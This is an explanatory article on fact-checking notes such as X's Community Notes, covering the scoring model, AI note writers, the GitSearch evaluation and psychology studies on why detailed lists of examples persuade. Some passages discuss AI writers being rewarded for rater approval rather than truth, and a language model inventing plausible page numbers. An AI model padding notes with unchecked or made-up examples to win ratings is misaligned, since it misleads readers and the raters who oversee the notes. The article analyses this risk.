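# Why raters prefer listed examples to abstract corrections, and how to evaluate generated fact-checking notes

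## What a fact-checking note is and how notes are rated

A fact-checking note is a short text that appears with a social media post, corrects it or adds context, and cites sources. The best-known examples are Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write the notes and other volunteers decide which ones the public sees. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since tried similar schemes. AI systems have also written notes for X since 2025 ("generated notes").

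Notes are usually judged by raters, who are people who score or rank them, and sometimes by an LLM judge, a large language model that takes the rater's place. Both mostly judge whether a note is helpful, and a note can seem helpful for reasons that have little to do with whether it is true. One possible reason is that it lists examples. A correction full of names and dates may be rated above one that states the general fact, even when both are true and cite the same source. That preference can be sound, because a list is sometimes better evidence. But if a list only looks like better evidence, a writer who wants high ratings has a motive to add examples without checking them.

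### Two notes on one post

Suppose a user posts, "No woman has ever won the Nobel Prize in Physics." Two people write notes, and both cite the Nobel Foundation's list of laureates.

> **Note A.** This is false. Women have won the Nobel Prize in Physics, both in the early years of the prize and recently.

> **Note B.** This is false. Marie Curie shared the prize in 1903, Maria Goeppert Mayer in 1963 and Donna Strickland in 2018.

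Note A is an *abstract correction*, which states the conclusion or a general fact without listing instances. Note B is an *enumerated correction*, which lists particular instances against the claim. The notes differ in *specificity*, the extent to which a note gives names, dates, figures or instances instead of a general statement. They do not differ in *accuracy*, which is whether a note's statements are true and supported by the cited sources.

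*Exhaustiveness* is how much of the relevant evidence a note covers. Note B is not fully exhaustive because it omits Andrea Ghez (2020) and Anne L'Huillier (2023). Adding the day and month of each award would make the note more specific but no more exhaustive. The note would look more exhaustive if it included Lise Meitner, but it would be inaccurate, because she helped explain nuclear fission but never won a Nobel Prize.

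A reader who does not know the history might find the version with Meitner the most convincing. *Persuasiveness* is how far a note moves readers towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Researchers who care whether readers end up with true beliefs therefore often measure *discernment*, which is how much more readers believe true claims than false ones. A *helpfulness rating* is a rater's overall verdict on a note, combining accuracy, clarity, sourcing, relevance and tone.

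In this example, a preference for Note B would be reasonable. The post makes a claim about every prize ever awarded, so one counterexample refutes it, and a reader can look up Donna Strickland in seconds. But if a post alleges that burglary has risen across a city, a list of five streets where it fell proves little, while the city-wide figure settles the matter. Notes A and B would also make a poor test of whether raters prefer examples, because they differ in length and ease of checking too. A proper test needs a *counterfactual pair*, meaning two versions of a text that differ in one chosen feature and are otherwise as alike as possible.

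### From proposal to display on X

X started Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Anyone who joins as a contributor can rate notes, and those with a good enough record can write them. According to *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study by the American think tank R Street Institute, a note's writer must first classify the post as potentially misleading or not misleading. They can also mark the kind of problem, such as a factual error or missing context.

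Other contributors then rate the note Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful, and tick reasons for their rating. Each reason has its own field in the public data. One record, Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), shows a Helpful rating with a tick for clarity. Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* also lists good sources, a direct answer to the post's claim and neutral language as reasons in a note's favour. Against a note, raters can tick that it has insufficient sources, misses key points, is unnecessary or contains incorrect information. Raters can therefore report an error if they spot one, but they can tick any of the favourable reasons above without checking the facts.

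Every note begins with the status Needs More Ratings. It may later become Currently Rated Helpful, which makes it publicly visible, or Currently Rated Not Helpful. According to X, a note appears once enough contributors with different points of view have rated it helpful. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the programme, reports that this takes about ten ratings in practice. In June 2026, 54% of the notes with the status Needs More Ratings had fewer than ten ratings.

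Once a note qualifies, X waits briefly before displaying it. The note's status can still change until two weeks after its creation, when it locks. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that about 9% of notes ever become public, on average 26 hours after the post.

### The scoring model

X does not simply count votes. Its core algorithm codes the three possible ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and tries to predict each one with a formula:

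predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater factor × note factor)

The predicted rating is r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ, where u stands for the rater and n for the note. The overall mean μ captures how generous raters are in general, and the rater intercept iᵤ captures how lenient this particular rater is. The factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept iₙ is the part of the note's appeal that rater leniency and shared viewpoints don't explain.

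The algorithm chooses the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings (by least squares), without any labels for which side each person is on. People who tend to rate the same notes in the same way therefore end up near each other on the line. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) points out that in practice this line corresponds closely to left and right in politics.

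A small invented example shows why a high note intercept signals agreement across viewpoints. Suppose the overall mean is 0.2 and all raters are equally lenient, with rater intercepts of zero. Nine raters have a factor of +1 and one has a factor of −1. The nine rate a note Helpful (1) and the other rates it Not Helpful (0), giving it a high average of 0.9. The formula fits both ratings exactly only with a note factor of 0.5 and a note intercept of 0.3. If all ten raters find a second note Helpful, its average is only slightly higher, at 1.0, but its note factor is 0 and its note intercept is much higher, at 0.8.

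The display threshold lies between those two intercepts. Laprevotte reports that, as of November 2026, the core algorithm requires a note intercept of at least 0.40, a note factor smaller than 0.5 in absolute value, and other conditions such as a minimum surplus of helpful over unhelpful ratings. A note counts as Not Helpful if its intercept is −0.08 or lower, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Notes can also be published through a second model, the Gaussian scorer, which X added in November 2025 and which can publish notes with fewer ratings. When Laprevotte rebuilt the core algorithm and ran the published notes through it, only 59.2% met both of its main conditions.

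The intercept also depends on how many people rate a note. To avoid trusting a handful of early ratings, the algorithm adds a penalty that pulls intercepts towards zero. Laprevotte calculates that the effect is roughly that of nine imaginary ratings of no helpfulness:

note intercept = average remainder × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the average remainder is the average of what is left of each rating after subtracting the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the match of viewpoints. With 10 ratings a note needs an average remainder of about 0.76 to reach 0.40, and with 50 it needs about 0.47. Laprevotte examined some 530,000 unpublished notes that failed only the intercept condition. About a third of them had a high enough average but too few ratings, so a note without public status is not necessarily bad.

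### Agreement and truth

The formula uses only ratings, with no expert verdict or check of the cited sources. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, name the lack of such a ground truth as a basic difficulty of crowd-sourced moderation. The algorithm is good at removing partisan taste, since it assigns one-sided support to the factors, but it cannot remove a taste that both sides share. If left-leaning and right-leaning raters both like lists of examples, their extra approval raises the note intercept, just as approval for accuracy does.

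Raters also have a reason to guess what others will think. In September 2022, X introduced a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches the note's eventual status and falls when it does not. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after the change. Among 1,202 raters active in both periods, the correlation between viewpoint match and rating fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Across the platform, raters from the smaller camp moved towards the larger one. The researchers interpret this as strategic conformity. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out every other cause, although long-standing raters did shift more than newcomers.

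The algorithm may also miss some disagreements among raters. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the model on 212.9 million ratings and found a second line of disagreement, which they interpret as trust in institutions. Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those neutral on the second line, but only 11.7% of those furthest from neutral. The two researchers acknowledge that some of the notes furthest from neutral may just have been less helpful.

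Public notes may still be mostly accurate. Miller and colleagues cite a medical study in which people checked notes on COVID-19 vaccines against medical knowledge and judged 97% of them entirely accurate. That is good evidence for one topic with plenty of authoritative sources, but it is a separate measurement from the helpfulness score.

### AI writers

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., June 2025) proposed that both people and language models should write notes, but only people should decide which ones to show. X adopted this arrangement and admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025. It labels AI-generated notes and puts them through the same rating process as all others.

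AI's share of notes grew quickly. R Street Institute found that AI accounts wrote 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of the publicly visible ones from September 2025 to March 2026. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of visible notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In the latest count, by Miller and colleagues, which covers 2 to 29 June 2026, a single AI system run by their own team, Community Writer, produced 41% of proposed notes and 52% of visible ones. The share for all AI writers must be higher. The count also leaves out Collaborative Notes, a feature from February 2026 in which AI drafts a note at a contributor's request and contributors then improve it, as Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) describes.

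The rules for AI writers reward notes that raters approve of. Before its notes can collect ratings, a new AI writer must pass three checks on its 50 most recent submissions: at least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must be free of abuse, and enough of them must score well on a small model that predicts whether raters will find a note relevant and free of opinion. None of these checks tests whether the notes are true. After that, the writer's daily allowance depends on its hit rate, which is Helpful notes minus Not Helpful notes as a share of the total. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. One of the Community Writer's two writing models also had extra training on what people had previously found helpful, which makes the system even more likely to write what raters like.

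### Head-to-head comparison and LLM judges

Outside X, researchers often show a rater two notes on the same post and ask which is better. The simplest summary is the *win rate*, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the rater prefers one system's output. Win rates can mislead when systems have faced different opponents, since it is easy to win against weak ones. The usual remedy is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a strength, s, and sets

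P(A beats B) = exp(s_A) / (exp(s_A) + exp(s_B))

Equal strengths give each side a 50% chance of winning. A gap of about 1.1 gives the stronger side odds of three to one, or 75%. The odds multiply along a chain, so if A has three-to-one odds of beating B, and B has the same odds of beating C, the model gives A nine-to-one odds of beating C, or 90%, even if nobody has compared A with C. Analysts choose the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Only the gaps between strengths matter, so analysts can set one strength to zero.

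A Bradley–Terry score has no absolute meaning, so the better of two false notes still gets a higher score. The score also reflects anything else that swayed the raters, including length and layout, unless the analyst adds separate terms for style.

An LLM judge can make either kind of judgement. A researcher gives a language model the post, one or two notes and some instructions, and the model returns a score or a choice. This is cheap and fast, but the meaning of the result depends heavily on the judge's training and the material it receives. The Community Writer uses both kinds of judge to filter its drafts. Its Helpfulness Rejector is a version of X's Grok model further trained to predict whether a note will win Helpful status, so it estimates approval and can pick up any preference raters have for lists. Its Screenshot Rejector receives images of the post and of the pages that the note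 cites. If a draft claims that a photograph is out of context, the cited page must contain the same photograph. This checks one part of accuracy, since it can catch a mismatch between a note and its source but not an error in the source.

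## The GitSearch comparison: an accurate note ranked below longer lists of examples

Singh, Jaidka and colleagues (2026) suggest in *GITSEARCH* that raters like lists of examples. They studied GitSearch, an AI system that writes notes for political posts on X, and found that raters usually preferred its notes to those of two other systems, and even to human-written notes that X had made public. But some of its notes gave correct evidence against a post and still ranked below notes with more examples. They illustrate this with a post about whether Donald Trump had ever used the word "enigma". The case is less clear than it looks, partly because of how the evaluation worked.

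### How GitSearch writes a note

A note can be true and still fail because it leaves out what raters want to know. GitSearch therefore looks for missing information before it searches the web. It uses a language model for each of its three steps.

In the first step, the model reads the post and any volunteer notes that still need more ratings, then lists the *information gaps*. There are six types: claims without evidence, contradictions, vague references, missing context, sources that need checking, and parts of the post that no note covers. For each gap, the model writes a short description, a search query and a severity score from 1 to 5. If a post has no notes yet, the model treats every factual claim in it as a possible gap. Singh and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the model had identified accurate and well-grounded gaps in 85.4% of cases.

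In the second step, a model with web search receives the post, the notes and the gaps, and writes a short fact-checking article with links. In the third step, a model without web access condenses the article into a note of at most 280 characters, counting each link as one character and using only claims and links from the article. The article can describe every instance that the search found, but the note has room for only a few.

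### The human evaluation

The test set consisted of 488 posts about US politics from 1 May to 6 September 2025, each with at least one note that X had made public. For the human evaluation, Singh and colleagues took a random sample of 100 posts and collected four notes on each, or 400 in total:

- a public note by a volunteer;
- a note by GitSearch;
- a note by a plain web-search agent, which is the same language model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) with a single instruction to search the web and write a note;
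- a note by Supernotes-Lite, which summarises the existing volunteer notes without searching.

Two raters evaluated 50 posts each. Both knew US politics and had research experience in computational social science or language processing. For every note, they answered yes-or-no questions about its facts, sources, relevance and context, then scored its helpfulness from 1 to 5. Finally, they ranked the four notes on each post from most to least useful.

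| Source of note | Factually correct | Sources support it | Relevant to the post | All necessary context | Helpfulness (1–5) | GitSearch's win rate against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitSearch | 99% | 91% | 97% | 87% | 3.87 | – |
| Human volunteer | 94% | 87% | 93% | 69% | 3.36 | 69% |
| Web-search agent | 96% | 89% | 85% | 65% | 3.44 | 59% |
| Supernotes-Lite | 96% | 73% | 91% | 53% | 3.14 | 81% |

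The raters judged nearly all the notes from each source factually correct. The notes differed much more in context, with 87% of GitSearch's containing all the necessary context, compared with 69% of the human-written ones. The differences between GitSearch and the human writers were statistically significant for context and helpfulness, but not for accuracy. Singh and colleagues conclude that raters preferred GitSearch's notes mainly because they covered more context.

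That is plausible, but the same person judged a note's context and its helpfulness back to back, so a rater who liked the note for some other reason may have been generous on both questions. Raters also had instructions to rank notes by factuality, completeness and overall helpfulness, so a rater who put a fuller list of examples above a shorter one may have been following those instructions. The evaluation therefore can't show whether raters would favour examples without being asked to reward completeness.

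The GitSearch comparison is also a weak test of whether detail can hide errors, because the sample had so few inaccurate notes that raters had little chance to reward one for being detailed. HealthNotes, a health benchmark described later, comes closer to testing this.

### How much the win rates show

A win rate from 100 comparisons is quite imprecise. If the comparisons are independent, the standard error of a win rate p from n comparisons is √(p(1 − p)/n). For GitSearch against the web-search agent this gives

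√(0.59 × 0.41 / 100) ≈ 0.049

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, or about 10 percentage points, so it runs from roughly 49% to 69%. The interval includes 50%, which means that this result alone doesn't rule out that raters had no preference between the two systems. The win rate over human notes is on firmer ground, with an interval of about 60% to 78%. (How many comparisons a study needs is a question for the later section on designs.)

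Even these intervals are probably too narrow if the aim is to learn what raters in general prefer. Two people made all the judgements, so an unusual liking for detail in one of them would have affected half of the sample. Each post had only one rater, so the rankings can't show how often two people would have agreed. X also publishes a note only if people with different viewpoints like it, and two researchers can't represent that range of viewpoints.

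The win rates may also reflect more than the quality of GitSearch's search. Singh and colleagues gave GitSearch and the web-search agent the same model and a single search call each, and they attribute the difference in quality to GitSearch's list of gaps. But GitSearch also read the existing volunteer notes, while the agent saw only the post. GitSearch must have had notes to read for all 100 posts, since Supernotes-Lite can't write anything for a post without them. GitSearch was also instructed, in its final step, to maximise the note's completeness, which is one of the things the raters had to reward. The web-search agent had no such instruction.

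The human writers had a different disadvantage, which was time. The test set came from a dataset of 78,698 posts, in which the median first note appeared less than six hours after the post. GitSearch could search much later, and its note on one test post cites a PBS article from 21 November 2025, more than ten weeks after the newest post in the test set. Some of the extra context may therefore have come from evidence that didn't exist when the volunteers were writing.

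Length is another possible explanation, because a note with more examples is usually longer. The later version of the paper includes regressions on note length, using 1,200 ordered comparisons. Each post has four notes, which make six pairs, so the 100 posts provide only 600 different pairs. Each pair appears twice, once from each note's side, and the second copy adds no information. An analysis that treated all 1,200 rows as independent would produce standard errors about 30% too small. Controlling for length also can't establish whether raters like examples, because adding examples usually makes a note longer, and the two effects are hard to separate in a regression.

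Across the whole test set, GitSearch's notes averaged 210 characters and 2.2 links, while the web-search agent's averaged about 248 characters and 3.9 links. If raters had simply chosen the longer note, or the one with more links, the agent should have won most of the time.

Singh and colleagues also had an LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, score the notes. It gave GitSearch and Supernotes-Lite almost identical average scores for helpfulness, although the human raters preferred GitSearch in 81% of comparisons. They gave the judge the public human-written note as a reference and told it to judge completeness by the facts in that note. Unlike with the two human raters, who were not limited to those facts, a generated note would therefore gain little from examples missing from the reference.

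### The "enigma" post

In discussing GitSearch's remaining weaknesses, Singh and colleagues write in the first version of the paper that in some cases its note was accurate but ranked below human or web-agent notes with a broader set of concrete examples, which the raters "may perceive as more convincing". This explanation is a guess about the raters' thinking, which the researchers did not test. The later version describes the weakness as "accurate but less exhaustive counterevidence", which a reader can check by comparing how much evidence the notes covered.

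The GitSearch paper doesn't count how many such cases there were. GitSearch lost 31 of its 100 comparisons with human notes and 41 of those with the web-search agent. These figures are only upper limits, because a loss could have many causes. The clearest published example is the "enigma" post.

A letter for the 50th birthday of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, allegedly written by Trump in 2003, contains the line "Enigmas never age, have you noticed that?" When the Wall Street Journal reported on the letter in July 2025, Trump called it fake and said he doesn't talk like that. Sean Davis, the head of the right-wing publication The Federalist, then posted that he had asked the chatbot Grok to search everything Trump had said or written, and that it found no record of the word "enigma."

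Trump had used the word "enigma" before, and Mother Jones' *Did That Weird Birthday Letter to Jeffrey Epstein Sound Like the Work* lists five examples. He twice called his rival Ben Carson an enigma in 2015. He used the word twice in his 2004 book *Trump: How to Get Rich*, including once about the newsreader Dan Rather, and once in *Trump: Surviving at the Top* (1990), about the boxing promoter Don King.

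All four notes on the post contradicted Davis. The table gives their content as the researchers' ranking table presents it, in paraphrase.

| Rank | Source of note | Helpfulness | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Human volunteer | 5 | Trump used the word at least twice at a 2015 rally, and also in his books. |
| 2 | Web-search agent | 4 | He used it multiple times in rallies and books; the note cites several news sources. |
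| 3 | GitSearch | 3 | Records show that he used it in speeches and books. |
| 4 | Supernotes-Lite | 3 | He has used it, as video footage and Grok itself confirm. |

This ranking only partly fits the idea that raters like examples. The winning note gives a number, an event and a year, while GitSearch's note mentions only speeches and books in general. But the web-search agent's note names no more instances than GitSearch's does. Its advantages are the phrase "multiple times" and its larger number of sources. If those won it second place, the rater was responding to the sourcing or to the impression of many examples, since the note doesn't list any. Supernotes-Lite may have come last because it cites Grok as evidence in a dispute about whether Grok had searched properly.

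A bigger problem is that the rater may have seen a different GitSearch note. In the appendix to the later version, Singh and colleagues show the output of each GitSearch step for this post. The search step found the 2015 rally, in Fort Dodge, Iowa, and the uses in both books. The final note keeps most of this, mentioning that Trump used the word twice about Carson at a 2015 rally and naming both books with their years. It is more specific than any of the four notes in the ranking table.

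The ranking is compatible with a preference for examples if the rater saw the vague version, but it is evidence against that preference if the rater saw the version in the appendix, because the note with the most named instances came third. The appendix may show text from a later run of the system, since a language model can produce different text each time.

The ranking table may contain summaries of the notes. In the first version of the paper, the table's text for a web-agent note on another post ends with a comment that the note doesn't address the specific claim, which a system is unlikely to write about its own note. The researchers call the texts excerpts, but at least some seem to include an assessment of the note, so any comparison of how many examples each note contained is unreliable.

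Another ranked post shows why it is hard to find a pattern in single cases. On 16 July 2025, amid reports that Trump might dismiss Jerome Powell, the chair of the US Federal Reserve, a user posted the single word "FIRED." GitSearch came first with a note that Powell had not been fired that day and that Trump had called it "highly unlikely". Supernotes-Lite came second with a note that denied the firing and described the post as expressing a wish, but didn't quote Trump. The human note came third, with a helpfulness score of 2, even though it made the same two points as GitSearch's note, without the date. The rater may have valued an explanation of what the post meant, but one person's ranking of four notes isn't enough to tell.

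### True but beside the point

Some general notes rank low because they don't answer the post, which is easy to mistake for a dislike of general notes as such. One post in the evaluation, about efforts in Congress to release the government's files on Epstein, claimed that Democrats had voted to have the US government publish child sexual abuse material. The web-search agent wrote that US law makes it a crime to produce or distribute such material. The Supernotes-Lite note also relied mainly on existing law. Both were right about the law, but raters placed the web-search agent's note fourth, with a helpfulness score of 2, and the Supernotes-Lite note third, with a score of 3.

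These notes failed because they were largely irrelevant. One way to test relevance is to assume that a note is true and ask whether the post's claim could still be true. If Trump has used the word "enigma", the claim that he never did must be false. A note saying only that he has used it is an abstract correction, but it is enough to refute the claim. But if publishing abuse material is illegal, Democrats could still have voted for it, since legislators can vote to change the law. More detail, such as the names and years of five criminal statutes, wouldn't help because the note still wouldn't show what Democrats voted for.

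The top-ranked note, by GitSearch, contained no list either. Its one main point was that the Epstein Files Transparency Act explicitly forbids releasing such material, along with victims' personal information. The human-written note came second. It named the amendment by the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna and pointed out that it didn't compel the government to publish the material. Arguably the human note passes the test better, because GitSearch relied on legislation that seems to have passed only after the post appeared. Both beat the general notes by dealing with what Congress was considering. A study that only counted how often specific notes beat general ones would treat this case as evidence of a preference for detail, though relevance explains it just as well.

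Singh and colleagues also give an example of a GitSearch note that was specific but probably irrelevant. In July 2025 a user wrote, "I thought Tucker said this doesn't exist?" and added a remark about Iran. The post was apparently about a document, and "Tucker" was the commentator Tucker Carlson. GitSearch never found the document. It relied on a volunteer's note for the idea that "this" meant *moharebeh*, an offence under Iranian law that involves taking up arms to frighten people. In its final note, GitSearch wrote that Carlson had not denied that the offence exists, that he had warned against war with Iran, and that the punishment can be execution. The note had three links, but its relevance depended on a guess about what the user meant.

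In the first version's results, Singh and colleagues grouped the LLM judge's scores by type of gap. GitSearch's notes on posts with vague references like this one scored lowest on every measure in the comparison, and its notes on contradictions or claims without evidence did best. The "enigma" post was of the easier kind, because it made a clear claim that a search could check.

### When more examples are better evidence

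Davis's post implied that Trump had never used the word, so one genuine example refutes it, as with the Nobel Prize post. But a single example might be misquoted or fake, so further examples make the refutation more reliable.

Suppose each instance in a note has a 90% chance of being genuine, independently of the others. With k instances, the chance that at least one is genuine is 1 − 0.1ᵏ, and the chance that all are genuine is 0.9ᵏ.

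| Instances in the note | Chance that at least one is genuine | Chance that all are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.9999 | 0.66 |
| 8 | 0.99999999 | 0.43 |

With four instances, the refutation of "never" is almost certain to stand, but there is about a one-in-three chance that the note contains an error. A second instance reduces the chance that the refutation fails from 10% to 1%. A fourth reduces it only from 0.1% to 0.01%, and lowers the chance that the whole note is correct from 73% to 66%.

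Raters should welcome a longer list of examples when judging whether a note refutes a post, but be more wary of it when judging whether everything in the note is true. The GitSearch evaluation asked raters for a yes-or-no answer on whether the information in a note was factually correct. On a strict reading, a note with three genuine examples and one false one fails that question even if its conclusion is right. A single accuracy verdict doesn't show whether the conclusion was wrong or only one of the examples. It is better to check each example separately and then judge whether the genuine ones are enough to support the conclusion.

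The calculation depends heavily on assuming that the instances are independent. If a writer copies eight instances from one article, and there is a 10% chance that the article is a complete fabrication, the chance that at least one instance is genuine cannot exceed 90%, however long the list. The conclusion is safer when the instances come from more separate sources. In the "enigma" case, two of the uses come from the 2004 book, so adding the 1990 book or the 2015 speech gives a sceptical reader more than the second quotation from the 2004 book does.

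An extra example can weaken a note. GitSearch's fact-checking article listed the birthday letter as a further, disputed use of "enigma", and mentioned that Trump denied writing it. A House of Representatives committee released a copy of the letter in September 2025, as Abels (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact in *A birthday letter to Jeffrey Epstein*. But people were discussing Trump's vocabulary because they disagreed about who wrote the letter, so counting it as one of his uses would assume that he wrote it. GitSearch's final note made a better argument by leaving the letter out.

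Another good reason to prefer several examples is that the wider dispute was about whether Trump would naturally use the word "enigma". One use in 35 years would be weak evidence of that. Uses in 1990, 2004 and 2015, about a boxing promoter, a newsreader and a political rival, are much better evidence that the word is part of his ordinary vocabulary. Mother Jones draws a similar conclusion. A rater considering this wider question could reasonably rank the note with the most examples first, even though one example was enough to refute the post.

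Raters may also care less about the number of examples than about whether they can check them. Anyone who has the book can confirm "On page 166 of *How to Get Rich*, about Dan Rather" in a minute, while "In speeches and books" would take a lot of searching. A note with that one page reference would be an excellent answer to "never", and raters may well like it as much as a list of four examples. None of the four notes in the ranking table gave a single precise reference, so we can't tell from the comparison whether raters prefer many examples or one precise example.

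When a post makes a claim about a rate or a trend, like the earlier one about burglary, the value of a list of examples depends on how the writer chose them. Suppose a post claims that 80% of an airline's flights arrive late, and a note lists four that arrived on time. If the airline has thousands of flights, a writer looking for four punctual ones will find them whether the true share of late flights is 80% or 20%, so the list is no evidence either way. A list of forty chosen the same way would be no better.

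The same four flights would be strong evidence if the writer had picked them at random. If 80% of flights are late, the chance that four random ones are all on time is 0.2⁴, or 0.0016. If only 20% are late, the chance is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, which is 256 times as high. A rater usually can't tell from the finished note whether the writer sampled flights at random or searched for on-time ones, because the two notes could be identical. The airline's overall punctuality figure avoids this problem, but a note that gives it may look less substantial than a list of flight numbers and dates.

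## Experiments on why detail and long lists seem convincing

Singh and colleagues guessed that raters find a longer list of examples more convincing, but they didn't test why. Psychologists have studied several possible reasons since the 1980s. Detail may make an author seem well informed, concrete wording may make a statement seem true, a list may make a category seem larger, and people with little at stake may simply count the arguments. The evidence is uneven. The effect of concrete wording almost vanished in a larger replication, and naming instances sometimes makes a claim seem less likely.

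### Trivial detail and the credible witness

In the late 1980s the psychologists Bell and Loftus asked volunteers to act as jurors and read about court cases in which eyewitnesses contradicted each other. The cases included a civil one, in which the volunteers divided the blame between the two sides, and a criminal one about a robbery and murder. Bell and Loftus varied how much detail each witness gave. Witnesses who gave more detail seemed more credible, and the volunteers' verdicts moved in their favour. *Trivial persuasion in the courtroom* (1989) reported that even details with no bearing on who committed the crime could make the defendant seem guiltier.

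The volunteers' reasons suggest how this works. Some inferred that a witness who remembered trivial things must have a good memory in general, and so must also remember the culprit well. The detail therefore made everything else the witness said more believable to them.

That inference can be wrong. Psychology and Society's *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?* cites a 1981 experiment by Wells and Leippe in which people who correctly identified a culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. This may be because studying a face leaves less attention for the surroundings.

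The effect of trivial detail is not firmly established either. Bell and Jones (1994) found no statistically significant effect of minor details on judgments of honesty in four studies, which Psychology and Society also cites. These studies did not exactly repeat the earlier experiments, because a witness can be honest and still have a poor memory, but they suggest that detail doesn't improve every judgment people make about a witness.

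A rater of fact-checking notes might similarly infer that a writer who gives exact names and dates has done careful research. A rater who reasons this way should prefer a correction that lists examples to an abstract one, but should also like irrelevant detail. For example, adding that Donna Strickland is Canadian should make the note more convincing to this rater, even though it doesn't help refute the post about women and the Nobel Prize in Physics. Adding that the Nobel Foundation is in Stockholm should have the same effect on a note without any examples.

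The inference is more reasonable when a writer who gives false details risks being caught, as when somebody might look up a page number. But a language model can produce a plausible page number without having seen the book, so detail in a generated note is weaker evidence of careful research unless the rater checks it.

### Concrete wording and judged truth

One sentence can be more concrete than another without containing more information. In *Truth From Language and Truth From Fit* (2010), Hansen and Wänke tested whether concreteness alone makes a sentence seem truer. They gave 46 psychology students at the University of Basel 52 trivia statements, half of them true, on subjects few people know about. Each statement had a concrete and an abstract version, and each student saw only one. One concrete version was "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson." The abstract version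 used "is by" instead of "wrote". Both are false, since the play is by Gotthold Ephraim Lessing.

The students rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true), and on average they rated the concrete versions higher. The effect size, Cohen's d_z, was 0.48. This is the average difference between a student's ratings of the two kinds of statement, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across students. If the differences are normally distributed, this means about 68% of students rated the concrete statements higher. The estimate was imprecise because there were so few students, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.19 to 0.78.

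In a second experiment, Hansen and Wänke traced the effect to the vividness of concrete statements, which are easier to picture. In two more experiments, they found the effect mainly when they had first put people in a concrete frame of mind or when the statement appeared in the foreground of a landscape photograph.

Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons (2019), in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the first experiment with about five times as many people. They fixed their methods and analysis in advance, and Hansen checked the English translations. They also excluded items whose answers participants said they already knew.

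| Experiment | People analysed | Concrete wording, average rating | Abstract wording, average rating | Effect size d_z (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replication in classrooms | 246 | 3.57 | 3.54 | 0.08 (−0.03 to 0.18) |
| Replication online | 220 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.22) |

Neither difference was statistically significant, and both intervals lie well below the original estimate of 0.48. A tiny effect remains possible, and the wording may matter more in German, the language of the original study. Henderson and colleagues also tested whether the choice of places explained the difference from the original result. Some of the original statements were about places near Switzerland, so they wrote new ones about places near their British and American participants, but the results hardly changed.

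Even a strong effect of wording would explain only part of a preference for examples. Both versions of the Dickens statement name the same person and play, but a correction that lists examples gives facts that an abstract one leaves out. If wording explained the preference, raters should prefer "Marie Curie won a share of the prize in 1903" to "Marie Curie was a joint laureate in 1903". The replications suggest a difference of about 0.03 points on a six-point scale, which is too small to explain much of the preference.

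### Listing the parts of a category

People often judge an event more probable when its description lists the ways it could happen. Tversky and Koehler (1994) explain this in *Support Theory* by proposing that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. "Death from a natural cause" and "death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" describe the same event, but the longer description may bring more evidence to mind.

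In the best-known example, one group judged the probability that a death in the United States was from a natural cause, and their average answer was 58%. Other people judged the parts of that category separately, giving heart disease 22%, cancer 18% and all other natural causes 33%. The three parts make up the whole category, so their probabilities should also add up to 58%, but they add up to 73%.

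The theory gives each description a level of support, s, which is the strength of the evidence that a person sees for it. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If natural causes have support of 58 and unnatural causes 42, the judged probability of a natural death is 58%. If a description that lists heart disease and cancer raises the support for natural causes to 70, and the support for unnatural causes stays at 42, the judged probability rises to 70/112, or 62.5%.

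The 73% and the 58% don't show that reading a list has this effect, because nobody in the example judged a list. The people who judged heart disease saw only heart disease. Support theory treats the two cases separately. If B and C together make up A, then

s(A) ≤ s(B or C) ≤ s(B) + s(C)

The first inequality is about adding a list to a description, and the second is about judging each part on its own. Only the first resembles the difference between an abstract correction and one that lists examples. Rottenstreich and Tversky tested it in 1997 with a description of a criminal trial. One group judged the probability that the trial would not end in a guilty verdict, and another judged the probability of "either a not guilty verdict or a hung jury". The second group's median estimate was higher, perhaps because some people in the first group had forgotten that juries can fail to agree.

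Doctors also judge a set of possibilities more likely when more of them are listed by name. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. About half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others had the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these cover the same possibilities. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

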